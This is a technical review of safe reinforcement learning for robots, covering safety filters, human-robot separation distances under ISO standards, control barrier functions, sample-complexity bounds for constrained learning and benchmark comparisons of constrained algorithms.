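The filter removed every violation in simulation, but on hardware it relied on an imperfect model. The manufacturer's description of the H1 was wrong by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of the robot's weight, and the team could only partly correct it. The filter estimates the remaining error from the robot's motion, but the estimate lags when a foot hits the ground. Muraccioli and colleagues prove that if the acceleration error is at most δ, a joint can exceed its speed limit by at most δ/λ, so some violations are consistent with the theory.

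### What the correction did to performance

The filter's effect on the real H1's walking is unknown. The team commanded the robot to stay in place, but the policy drifted, so they did not measure how well it followed velocity commands. They measured survival time in simulation instead, with 200 trials per controller.

Under aggressive speed commands, the median run lasted 2.59 seconds without the filter and 3.10 seconds with the better version of the filter. The unfiltered runs were shorter because the simulator stopped them at the first serious violation. When they were allowed to continue, they lasted about as long as the filtered ones. The filter therefore enforced the limits without measurably changing the robot's stability. Every filtered run still ended in a fall, which can damage a real humanoid more than briefly exceeding a joint speed limit.

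On uneven ground, the median run lasted 10–11 seconds with or without the filter. The constraints sometimes conflicted, which left the quadratic program with no solution. This happened at a rate of about 5% with the torque version and 11% with the acceleration version. The robot then had to damp its joints or follow the policy's torques up to their limits, and either way it lost the formal guarantee.

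The filter's effect on performance is clearer in a test on a real Kinova Gen3, a seven-joint arm. A policy trained without safety constraints moved the arm back and forth between two points 20 cm apart. Adding the filter changed the motion by no more than a 0.5 mm tolerance. The arm was not close to its limits, so the test shows that the filter barely interferes when it isn't needed. When the arm started from an unfamiliar position, the unfiltered policy drove a joint past its limit and triggered an emergency shutdown. The filter prevented this, although the paper does not report how accurately the arm then reached its target.

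On the H1, the filter needed about 0.35 milliseconds per cycle, less than 15% of the time available. Model error is a harder problem than computing time. A common remedy is to add a safety margin based on errors in recorded data, but *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that this can fail once the policy changes. The same margin covered from 0.3% to 95% of the model's errors, depending on which trained policy was in control. With a margin large enough to certify safety, most of the return on locomotion tasks was lost. In the paper's revised version, these results replace an earlier claim that formal safety did not reduce performance.

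## Robots among people and moving obstacles

A person may keep walking toward a robot while it brakes, so the robot has to allow for every place the person could reach before it stops. It must therefore slow down more than it would near a fixed obstacle. In a simulated factory task, a standard industrial speed rule held an arm to 15% of its normal speed on average. In another simulation, a learned arm reached its goals as often with a safety filter as without one, even though the filter guaranteed that the arm would be at rest before anyone touched it. That test did not measure how long the arm took, so the filter may have slowed it.

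### How far a person can walk while the robot brakes

Industrial standards call this approach *speed and separation monitoring*: the faster a robot moves, the further it must stay from people. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, give the formula for the minimum distance from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the international standards body ISO:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

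Here S_h is the distance the person covers before the robot stops, S_r the distance the robot covers before its brakes engage, and S_s its braking distance. The term C allows for a hand or arm that gets past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If no sensor measures the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 m/s when the person is more than 0.5 m away and 2 m/s when they are closer.

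Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, apply a rule of this kind to a UR10e, a six-joint industrial arm. They assume a reaction time of 0.15 s, braking at 2.5 m/s² and a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, with a margin of 0.25 m in place of the last three terms. An arm moving toward a person at 1 m/s then needs 0.15 + 1/2.5 = 0.55 s to stop, and the distance is

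S = 1.6 × 0.55 + 1 × 0.15 + 1²/(2 × 2.5) + 0.25 = 1.48 m.

For a fixed obstacle the first term disappears, and 0.60 m is enough. The same formula gives a speed limit for each distance. From one metre away, the arm may approach a wall at 1.6 m/s but a person at only about 0.56 m/s. Once the person is within 49 cm, the arm has to stand still.

Better brakes reduce the separation needed between the robot and the person, because the robot travels less far before stopping and the person has less time to walk toward it. If the arm could brake at 5 m/s², the required distance would fall from 1.48 m to 1.06 m, and three quarters of that reduction would come from the person walking less far before the robot stops.

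If a person near a robot arm might step toward it at 1.6 m/s at any moment, even the best safe policy has to slow the arm to allow for that step, even though most people are not about to walk into the robot and the arm could usually have moved faster without harm. The lost speed is avoidable, and the policy too conservative, only when engineers know enough to rule out some of the person's possible movements, for example because a sensor shows that the person is walking away.

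*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, did not cover robots that work alongside people, and that ISO/TS 15066 covered them instead. The formula's status changed in February 2025, when ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218-2, the part on robot cells, which incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 (ISO, 2025). Its annex on separation distance is normative, so a cell that relies on this approach must follow it to comply. The standard covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it does not apply to household robots.

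### What the rule costs in a robot cell

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a cell that uses a simple version of the rule, in which a laser scanner monitors two zones around the robot. The robot runs at full speed while the outer zone is empty and stops when someone enters the inner one. While someone is between the two boundaries, its speed is proportional to their distance from the inner zone. If the zones extended 0.5 m and 1.5 m from the robot, it would run at half speed for as long as a person stood 1 m away.

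Parma and colleagues measured how much such slowdowns can reduce a robot's output. Their simulated arm repeated a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds while a recorded person moved around it. Under the standard rule, the arm completed only 41 laps.

They then replaced the rule with a control barrier function. It uses the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict the smallest distance between person and arm during an emergency stop, and keeps that distance above 0.25 m. With this filter the arm completed 994 laps. Part of the gain came from letting the arm swerve around the person, whereas the standard rule only slows it along its planned path. But the arm strayed far from that path, and in a factory it may hit other equipment. Parma and colleagues therefore built another version that slows down as well as swerving and stays within a set distance of the path. This reduced the average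 path error by 63% in simulation and by about half on the real arm.

The prediction also gives a weaker guarantee than the standard rule, because it assumes the person's acceleration stays constant while the arm stops. If the person is standing still, an arm moving toward them at 1 m/s may come within 60 cm before it has to brake. If the person then steps forward, accelerating at 3 m/s², they will cover about 45 cm before the arm stops, which is more than the 25 cm margin. The standard rule would have started to slow the arm much earlier.

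Bricher and Müller reduced the performance loss by using a different constraint. ISO's rules also permit contact if the force and pressure are too low to injure anyone. Their system locates the person with a camera and neural networks and, instead of stopping the arm, slows it to a speed at which contact would be harmless. Some versions distinguish between body parts, since a hand tolerates more force than a head. On a screwdriving task with a KUKA arm, the system shortened the work cycle by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. They describe it as a feasibility study, and nobody has certified it for use.

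### A filter that checks every four milliseconds

None of these arms learned its task. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, applied the same principle to an arm that learns with soft actor-critic (SAC). They call their safety filter a shield. The policy chooses a new target position for the joints every 0.2 seconds, and the filter checks the motion every 4 milliseconds, in three steps:

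1. It plans the next 4 milliseconds of the motion, followed by braking to a complete stop along the same path.
2. It calculates every place the person's body could reach before the arm stops, assuming that no part of the body moves faster than 2 m/s.
3. It allows the next 4 milliseconds of motion only if the arm and the person's reachable space do not overlap at any time before the stop.

If they overlap, the arm performs the stop that the filter approved one step earlier. Because the arm starts at rest, it always has an approved stop available, as with the rollout filters described earlier. To make the check fast enough, the filter represents the arm and the body as capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. One check took 0.5 milliseconds on a laptop.

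Two design choices keep the filter from being too cautious. The first is hard braking. In normal motion each joint accelerates at up to 2 radians per second squared, but in an emergency it can brake at 10. From a top speed of 2 radians per second, it then stops in about 0.23 seconds instead of 1.13. A person's hand moving at 2 m/s covers 45 cm in the shorter time and almost 2.3 m in the longer one, so hard braking lets the arm work much closer to people.

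The second is frequent checking. If the filter had to approve each 0.2-second action in advance, it would have to allow for the hand moving 40 cm before braking began. Checking every 4 milliseconds cuts that distance to about a centimetre.

Thumm and Althoff prove that the arm will not touch anyone while it is moving. A person can still walk into the arm when it is stationary, which they count as a safe collision. The proof assumes that the arm follows its planned path exactly and that the sensors measure the person's position to within a known error.

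### Success with and without the filter

Thumm and Althoff tested the filter in simulation on a six-joint arm mounted on a desk. The simulation used recorded movements of a person walking up to the desk and working there with a wrench. In one experiment, the arm had to reach random positions, some of which the person blocked. In the other, the person stood in the way of the shortest path but never blocked the goal.

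| Experiment | Measure | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random goals | Collisions with a moving arm | About 20% of runs | None |
| Random goals | Success at the end of training | About 65% | About 65% |
| Person in the way | Collisions with a moving arm | Nearly every run at first, about 25% later | None |
| Person in the way | Success | Did not learn the task | Learned to go around the person |

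On random goals, the filter did not reduce the final success rate, although the arm learned slightly faster without it. About 10% of the filtered runs ended when the person walked into the stationary arm. Another 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the arm's path. A better policy could not have avoided most of those timeouts.

But the success rate is a coarse measure of performance. Each run allowed 100 actions, or about 20 seconds, so an arm that took twice as long because of repeated stops would still have succeeded if it finished in that time. The paper gives no task times or intervention counts.

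In the second experiment, the filter appears to have improved performance a great deal, but the unfiltered baseline was trained with a reward that could favor crashing. The arm lost one point for every action that did not reach the goal, and a collision ended the run. Before discounting, a run that crashed after 10 actions therefore scored −10, while a run that avoided the person but ran out of time scored −100. Thumm and Althoff also tried a large collision penalty, which did not improve training. Even so, the result mainly shows that a filter can help when ordinary training fails, as it did for Oh and colleagues' car on the Circle task.

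### Fewer emergency stops

An arm that often brakes hard is unpleasant to work beside, and it loses time speeding up again. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) therefore adds a second check before each action begins. The computer plans the whole action, followed by a stop, and tests whether the arm could touch the person at any point. If it could, the computer changes the action.

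They compared two ways of doing this. *Proactive replacement* tries random actions until one passes the check. *Proactive projection* looks for the safe point farthest along the line toward the arm's intended position. If either method finds no safe action, the arm takes a neutral one, such as staying where it is. The original filter keeps running, so the safety guarantee does not depend on the new check.

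The new check is more conservative than the filter. It assumes that the person might move at full speed throughout the action, whereas the filter would have kept measuring the person's position, which might have hardly changed. The check therefore rejects some actions that the arm could have completed safely.

In a simulated reaching task beside a recorded person, the filter alone intervened in up to 7.5% of actions early in training and 2.5% after training. Both new methods reduced the rate after training to about 0.25%, which is one intervention instead of ten in a full run of 400 actions. This extra caution did not lower the reward with replacement and lowered it only slightly with projection.

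Projection worked better on the Safety Gym tasks, in which a simulated robot drives to goals or buttons among obstacles. It greatly reduced interventions with a small loss of return. Replacement was less effective there because it often failed to find a safe action by random sampling.

Two more familiar approaches did worse. The first subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward each time the filter intervenes. On a button task, a penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the filter intervened, while a penalty of 0.1 made the robot avoid interventions above all else and ruined its performance. Markgraf and colleagues' penalty, which grows with the size of the correction, worked better on some tasks. The second approach, a Lagrangian method that limits the number of interventions, did not find a good policy for the reaching task, even after exhaustive tuning.

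The reaching-task results show that engineers can remove most interventions with little loss of performance. They do not show how much the filter itself reduces performance, because all the policies trained with it. Thumm and colleagues also ran the policies on a real Schunk arm, where the new methods produced smoother motion and fewer interventions, but they report no figures for these runs.

### When stopping is not enough

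Thumm and Althoff did not count it as a failure if a person walked into the stopped arm, so their arm could always make itself safe by stopping. A mobile robot in the path of a moving vehicle cannot make itself safe this way. Liu and colleagues tested this harder case with ATACOM, the method that kept the air hockey arm within its limits by reshaping the policy's commands.

A simulated point robot had to reach a target while avoiding up to ten moving obstacles. The hand-written policy only pulled the robot toward the target, so ATACOM had to handle all the avoidance. It adds a motion that cancels each obstacle's approach, so it needs to know how fast the obstacle is moving. Once the obstacle has passed, ATACOM stops compensating. In an earlier example without this feature, the robot followed the departing obstacle and was slow to resume its course.

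The team ran 1,000 episodes per setting and gave the controller exact velocities, velocities estimated from noisy position measurements, or no velocities. The table shows success rates with ten obstacles moving in fixed circles, and the average episode length in brackets.

| Top speed of the obstacles | Exact velocities | Estimated velocities | No velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the robot's | 100% (281 steps) | 93% (335 steps) | 55% (553 steps) |
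| Equal to the robot's | 90% (285 steps) | 64% (508 steps) | 34% (716 steps) |
| 1.5 times the robot's | 87% (356 steps) | 58% (540 steps) | 24% (417 steps) |

With slow obstacles and exact velocities, the robot always succeeded, but it needed 20% more steps with ten obstacles (281) than with two (234). Estimating the velocities added another 19% to the step count and caused the first failures. The controller estimates velocity by dividing the change in position by a short time, so small position errors produce large velocity errors. If two measurements taken 0.1 seconds apart are each wrong by 1 cm, the estimated velocity can be wrong by 20 cm/s.

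An episode fails if the robot hits something or runs out of time. The average of 417 steps in the bottom row is probably short because episodes ended early in collisions.

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for the failures with exact velocities. The robot cannot fully cancel the approach of a faster obstacle, so the obstacle can catch it. When several obstacles close in at once, moving away from one may mean moving toward another, sometimes leaving no command that satisfies every constraint. The second problem caused collisions even when the obstacles were no faster than the robot.

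Part of this loss may be avoidable. ATACOM reacts to the obstacles' current positions and motion but does not predict whether a gap will close. Liu and colleagues suggest designing the constraints with reachability analysis, which calculates where everything could move next. A learned policy might also have avoided crowded areas, since these obstacles moved in predictable circles. But if a fast obstacle could turn toward the robot at any moment, there might be no safe set, and then no algorithm could guarantee safety.

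### Delivering a cup beside a person

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used ATACOM on TIAGo++, a wheeled service robot with two arms. One arm had to carry a cup to a target without spilling its contents or touching a person working at the same table. A neural network estimated the distance from points on the arm to the surface of the person's body, and ATACOM turned these distances into constraints.

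The policy trained in simulation alongside a recording of a person, who did not react to the robot. Training averaged about nine collisions over 2 million steps, so exploration was nearly but not perfectly safe. The finished policy brought the cup to within about 14 cm of the target.

The team then ran 25 trials with a real person, who looked at a phone while reaching for an object. The cup held sugar instead of water. The robot completed 96% of the trials without a spill and never touched the person, but zero collisions in 25 trials is still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 11%.

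The team tested no other method on this task, so it is unclear how much the constraints reduced performance, but simulations of other tasks give some indication. In one, TIAGo had to drive across a room while another robot moved about without avoiding it. ATACOM got closer to the goal than unconstrained SAC, with far fewer collisions. It also did better than a filter that corrected actions only when they broke a constraint, because the filter needed a wide safety margin to cope with a moving obstacle. However, a simple hand-written policy combined with ATACOM did better still, so the learned policy's remaining shortfall was at least partly due to incomplete learning.

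The real trials also depended on a motion-capture system that tracked the person precisely. Liu and colleagues say that their method needs near-perfect perception and an accurate low-level controller. They also say that their model of the person is simplified, since real people usually try to avoid a robot.

The constraint was much looser than the industrial rule. The closest distance between the robot and the person averaged 18.5 cm across trials, while the UR10e in the earlier example would have had to stand still at 49 cm. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 18.5 cm in 0.09 seconds, less than the UR10e's reaction time. If TIAGo's arm was still moving at that distance, it avoided contact partly because the person made no sudden movement toward it.

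## What safe learning costs in data and tuning

Training a robot to come close to the best safe policy can take a lot of data and tuning. Oh and colleagues proved that an ideal safety filter still allows the robot to achieve the best safe return, but the learner has to collect enough data to find a policy that does so, and engineers have to specify the constraint and choose the algorithm's settings. In theory, a constraint adds almost nothing to the data needed if the policy may exceed the limit slightly, but it can multiply the data needed by hundreds if the policy may not exceed the limit at all.

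### Small violations or none

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) calculates how many samples an algorithm needs to solve a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), that is, to find a policy whose return is within ε of the best safe policy's. For each sample, the algorithm picks a state and an action, and a simulator returns the next state. The CMDP has S states and A actions, and the reward and cost at each step lie between 0 and 1.

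In the relaxed version of the problem, the policy's expected cost may also exceed the limit by ε. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of samples needed is

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²),

which is the same as for a problem with no constraint. In the strict version, the expected cost must not exceed the limit at all, and the number rises to

SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²).

Here ζ, the *Slater constant*, is the difference between the cost limit and the expected cost of the safest possible policy. Vaswani and colleagues prove that their algorithm achieves this bound and that no algorithm can do better on the hardest problems.

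The strict version therefore needs 1/((1 − γ)ζ)² times as many samples as the relaxed one. With γ = 0.99, neither the total reward nor the total cost of a run can exceed 100. If the limit is 25 and the safest policy has a cost of 15, the room ζ is 10 and the strict version needs about 100 times as many samples. Lowering the limit to 20 halves the room to 5 and raises the factor to 400.

This is because an algorithm with imperfect estimates has to aim slightly below the limit to be sure of meeting it. The best return is a concave function of the limit, so with a room of 10, each unit of cost the algorithm stays below the limit reduces the return by at most 100/10 = 10 units. To lose no more than 1 unit of return, it may have to aim within 0.1 units of the limit, which requires a cost estimate about that accurate. The relaxed version allows an error of 1 unit, and making an estimate ten times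 as accurate takes 100 times as many samples.

Two later papers found the same 1/ζ² growth in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) covers a learner that can sample only the states it reaches by moving through its environment. With runs of H steps, the learner needs about SAH³/ε² samples in the relaxed version and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) in the strict one. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) covers tasks that go on indefinitely, where the number of samples also grows with 1/ζ².

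These formulas describe the worst case for a finite list of states, so they can't predict the training time of a particular robot that uses a neural network. Even the strict version limits only the expected cost. For a hard constraint, which leaves no room to spare, the bound becomes infinite. A robot that must never fail therefore needs knowledge that does not come from sampling, such as a guaranteed braking distance.

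### Starting from a safe policy

The simulator in Vaswani and colleagues' analysis can return samples from dangerous states without harm, but a robot exploring safely on hardware must avoid those states. Huang, Yang and Liang (2023) study safe exploration in reward-free learning, where the robot first explores without knowing its task and must learn enough about its surroundings to plan for any reward it receives later. In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, they prove that their algorithms obey a safety constraint throughout exploration, with high probability, and need about as many samples as unconstrained ones.

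This is consistent with the strict bound because the learner starts with more information. Huang and colleagues give it a policy already known to be safe, which it can follow while trying small variations. The baseline is also easier to match, because preparing for every possible reward takes a lot of data even without a constraint. The regret bound that Wendl and colleagues proved for their race car algorithm assumes a safe prior policy too.

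Sample bounds usually leave out the training needed to produce a safe starting policy. Oh and colleagues' simulated car, for example, needed far more training for its safety filter than for its tasks. If a robot already has a reliable but slow controller, it may need almost no extra training for a safe starting policy.

### Testing a new policy before it runs

A team with a safe controller and a simulator can train a faster policy in simulation, but must then check whether that policy is safe on the real robot. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) proposes a test for this, called Dejavu, that uses only recordings of the safe controller, without running the new policy.

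The test reweights the recorded costs. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each of the first five actions in a recorded run, the cost at the fifth step is multiplied by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. The average of the weighted costs over many runs equals the new policy's expected cost. Dejavu calculates an upper confidence bound on this average and approves the new policy once the bound falls below the limit. The bound is valid at every sample size, so engineers can check it after each batch of runs and stop as soon as the policy passes.

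A robot that keeps improving needs many such tests. If each had a 5% chance of approving an unsafe policy, the chances could add up to 100% after 20 tests, making the guarantee worthless. Dejavu therefore divides a fixed total risk into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never add up to more than the whole, and passes unused risk on to later tests. In their experiments, Tangri and Calliess allowed a 10% total risk that at least one policy would break the limit, including a 2.5% risk that the first one was unsafe.

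The number of real runs depends on the slack s, the amount by which the new policy's cost is below the limit. It grows roughly in proportion to

ln(1/α) · max(1 + σ²/s², Γ/s),

where α is the risk allowed for this test, σ is the standard deviation of the weighted cost, and Γ is the difference between the largest possible weighted cost and the limit. When the first term dominates and σ is much larger than s, halving the slack quadruples the data, as in the strict CMDP bound.

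Suppose the limit is 25, the weighted cost has a standard deviation of 30 and a maximum of 125, and the allowed risk is 2%. With a slack of 5, the test requires between about 260 and 600 runs under the paper's bounds, if its internal settings are ideal. Halving the slack to 2.5 raises the range to between about 1,000 and 2,300 runs. At 20 seconds per run, the upper figure rises from 3.3 hours to 13 hours.

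The test remains valid with a poor simulator, but it can need much more data, because policies trained in that simulator may stay only slightly below the safety limit on the real robot. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, a 0.1% error in the simulator's next-state probabilities could make the real discounted cost up to 9.9 units higher than the simulated cost. This is a worst case, because simulator errors usually don't all push the robot toward danger.

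Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks, using a deliberately optimistic simulator for training and a different one as the "real" environment. Over 20 seeds, it kept within its permitted risk and earned more reward than the two other methods that stayed safe. One of these, an older testing method, hardly improved its starting policy. The other, SPiDR by As and colleagues, adds a penalty where simulators disagree. It used no data from the "real" environment, but Tangri and Calliess had to tune its penalty separately for each task. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which learned directly in the "real" environment, earned the most reward but often broke the limit.

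The data budget was 10 million steps for each of the two robot tasks. At 0.05 seconds per step, a physical version of the running robot would need almost six days of continuous operation. The method also restricts how quickly a policy can change. If the new policy were 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take the recorded action at each of 50 successive steps, the cost at the last step would be multiplied by about 9,100, and a few such runs would dominate the estimate. Tangri and Calliess therefore cap these weights and train each new policy to stay close to the old one. The old policy must also sometimes take the actions the new one prefers, so recordings of a controller with no randomness can't be used to certify a different one.

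*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) instead adapts the policy after it has started running on the real system. Under its theorem, the real cost can exceed the limit by an amount proportional to the error that remains after a limited number of real samples. This guarantee is closer to the relaxed CMDP problem, where a small overshoot is acceptable.

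### When nobody has written the constraint down

All these methods assume that the robot receives a signal when it violates a constraint, but sometimes engineers can only show it examples of safe behaviour. Papadopoulos and Vouros, in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, trained simulated robots this way on four Safety Gymnasium tasks. For each task, the learner received 40 demonstrations that people gave by keyboard, and it had access to the reward but not the safety cost.

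Their algorithm, SafeQIL, trains a network to estimate the probability φ that a state resembles the demonstrated ones. In its basic form, the learner then replaces the task reward r with

φr + (1 − φ)log φ.

With a task reward of 1, a familiar state with φ = 0.9 is worth about 0.89, while an unfamiliar one with φ = 0.1 is worth −1.97. SafeQIL also discourages the learner from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than a comparable demonstrated one. The robot can still leave the demonstrated states but has an incentive to return to them.

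The table compares SafeQIL with unconstrained soft actor-critic (SAC), the human demonstrators and VICRL, an earlier algorithm that infers the constraint from demonstrations. Each cell gives the average reward, followed by the average safety cost.

| Task | Unconstrained SAC | SafeQIL | VICRL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to goals | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Drive in a circle | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 24.3 / 0 |
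| Press buttons | 19.5 / 299.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push a box | 1.5 / 245.4 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 7.5 / 0 |

On the circle task, SafeQIL kept 46% of the unconstrained reward and cut the cost by 92%. VICRL had almost the same reward and a much lower cost. On the button task, VICRL again had the lowest cost of any learner, 88% below SAC's, but it failed the task, with a reward of −14.1. SafeQIL did not solve that task either.

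On the button task, people incurred no safety cost and still earned 72% of the unconstrained reward, so safety cannot explain a drop below zero. On the box task, they earned five times as much as unconstrained SAC, which had evidently not learned the task well. On the circle task, SafeQIL and VICRL slightly exceeded the human reward, but with some violations.

The people controlling the robot knew what to avoid, while the algorithms had to infer it and also learn to drive. Papadopoulos and Vouros did not include a constrained learner with access to the cost signal, so the gap between human and algorithm reflects both not knowing the constraint and ordinary incomplete learning.

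### How wide to make an uncertainty margin

A robot may also have to discover a constraint by measuring its surroundings. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) consider robots such as a rover that may skid as it crosses unknown ground. The rover is given the danger threshold but not which places exceed it. It estimates the danger with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a value at each unvisited place from nearby measurements and gives the uncertainty of each prediction.

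Robots usually act on such a prediction by adding a margin to it. Suppose the rover must avoid slopes steeper than 20 degrees, and it predicts that a passage slopes at 15 degrees, with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. With a margin of one standard deviation, it plans for 18 degrees and drives through. With a margin of two, it plans for 21 degrees and stays out, although the passage has a 95% chance of being safe. If there is no other route to the goal, the wider margin makes the rover fail its task. A fixed margin therefore prevents some accidents but causes some unnecessary failures, and the right width depends on how bad each would be.

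More data can reduce both. If the rover measures the ground nearby and the standard deviation falls to 2 degrees, the estimate with the wider margin is 19 degrees and the rover can use the passage. Shinde and colleagues use the model's uncertainty to choose where the robot gathers information next.

The robot must also allow for skidding. It may enter a place only if the place is safe, it can get there without risking an unsafe state, and it can then return to its safe starting area. A flat ledge may therefore remain off limits because the robot could slide off it on the way back. In the version with a finite set of states, the robot works outward from the starting area and adds new states as its measurements show them to be safe.

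Besides a safe starting area and the probabilities of skidding, Shinde and colleagues must assume a limit on how quickly danger can change from place to place. If the slope can change by at most 5 degrees per metre, a measurement of 10 degrees proves that everything within 2 m is below the threshold. If engineers cautiously assume 10 degrees per metre, the same measurement proves this only within 1 m, so the robot needs more measurements to cover the same ground.

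### The same task with different algorithms

Results vary greatly between algorithms, even when the constraint is known and simulated data are easy to generate. Tomilin and colleagues compared seven constrained methods and plain PPO on the eight CRAX tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Every run lasted 500 million steps. The table shows how often each method met the cost limit, and how often it earned the highest reward among the methods that did.

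| Method | How it handles cost | Best safe reward, out of 24 | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a penalty multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| FOCOPS | Bounds expected cost while limiting each policy update | 6 | 83% |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts the multiplier with a more responsive controller | 1 | 79% |
| P3O | Raises a penalty when violations occur | 8 | 71% |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 3 | 58% |
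| PPO with a cost penalty | Subtracts the cost from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Sauté | Adds the remaining cost budget to the state | 1 | 25% |
| Plain PPO | Ignores cost | 2 | 12% |

The most reliable method, PPO-Lagrangian, rarely earned the most reward. P3O did so most often, but it exceeded the safety limit in more than a quarter of the cases. It also learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight easiest-level tasks, but violated the constraint more during training on almost all of them. Faster learning is useful in a simulator, but the extra violations could be dangerous on a physical robot.

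Tuning has to be repeated because a penalty that works for one task may fail on a harder version of it. The simple cost penalty met the limit on 88% of the tasks at the easiest level, 38% at the middle level and 25% at the hardest. A good penalty can still match a specialised algorithm, as it did when the G1 humanoid learned to squat.

Three of the methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, kept safety cost close to the limit across most of the settings that Tomilin and colleagues tried. Reward varied much more, and depended more on general learning settings than on safety settings. It also depended on the learning algorithm. On the task where a humanoid walks under a low ceiling, the Lagrangian method earned a reward of 2,719 with PPO and 4,988 with SAC, and both versions met the cost limit.

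The inferred-constraint methods in Papadopoulos and Vouros's tests were just as sensitive to their settings. On the circle task, switching from one set of published settings to another reduced the average cost of an algorithm called ICRL from 178 to 34, but also reduced its reward from 28 to 8.

Chance also complicates these comparisons, because the same algorithm can succeed with one random seed and fail with another. On average across the CRAX tasks, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On the hardest tasks, it was still about ±30% with 20 seeds. Three seeds can also make results look more certain than they are, as on two tasks where the first three runs happened to agree but later runs showed that the true variation was larger.

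Finding good settings therefore takes many training runs. Testing ten settings with five seeds each takes 50 runs. On CRAX's simulated arm-reaching task, one PPO run takes 13 minutes on a single H100 graphics processor, so all 50 would take about 11 hours. A real arm making the same number of moves, at 0.02 seconds each, would need almost 16 years. Algorithms designed for hardware use far less data, but a team training on a real robot can still try only a few settings and may end up with a slower policy than the constraint requires.
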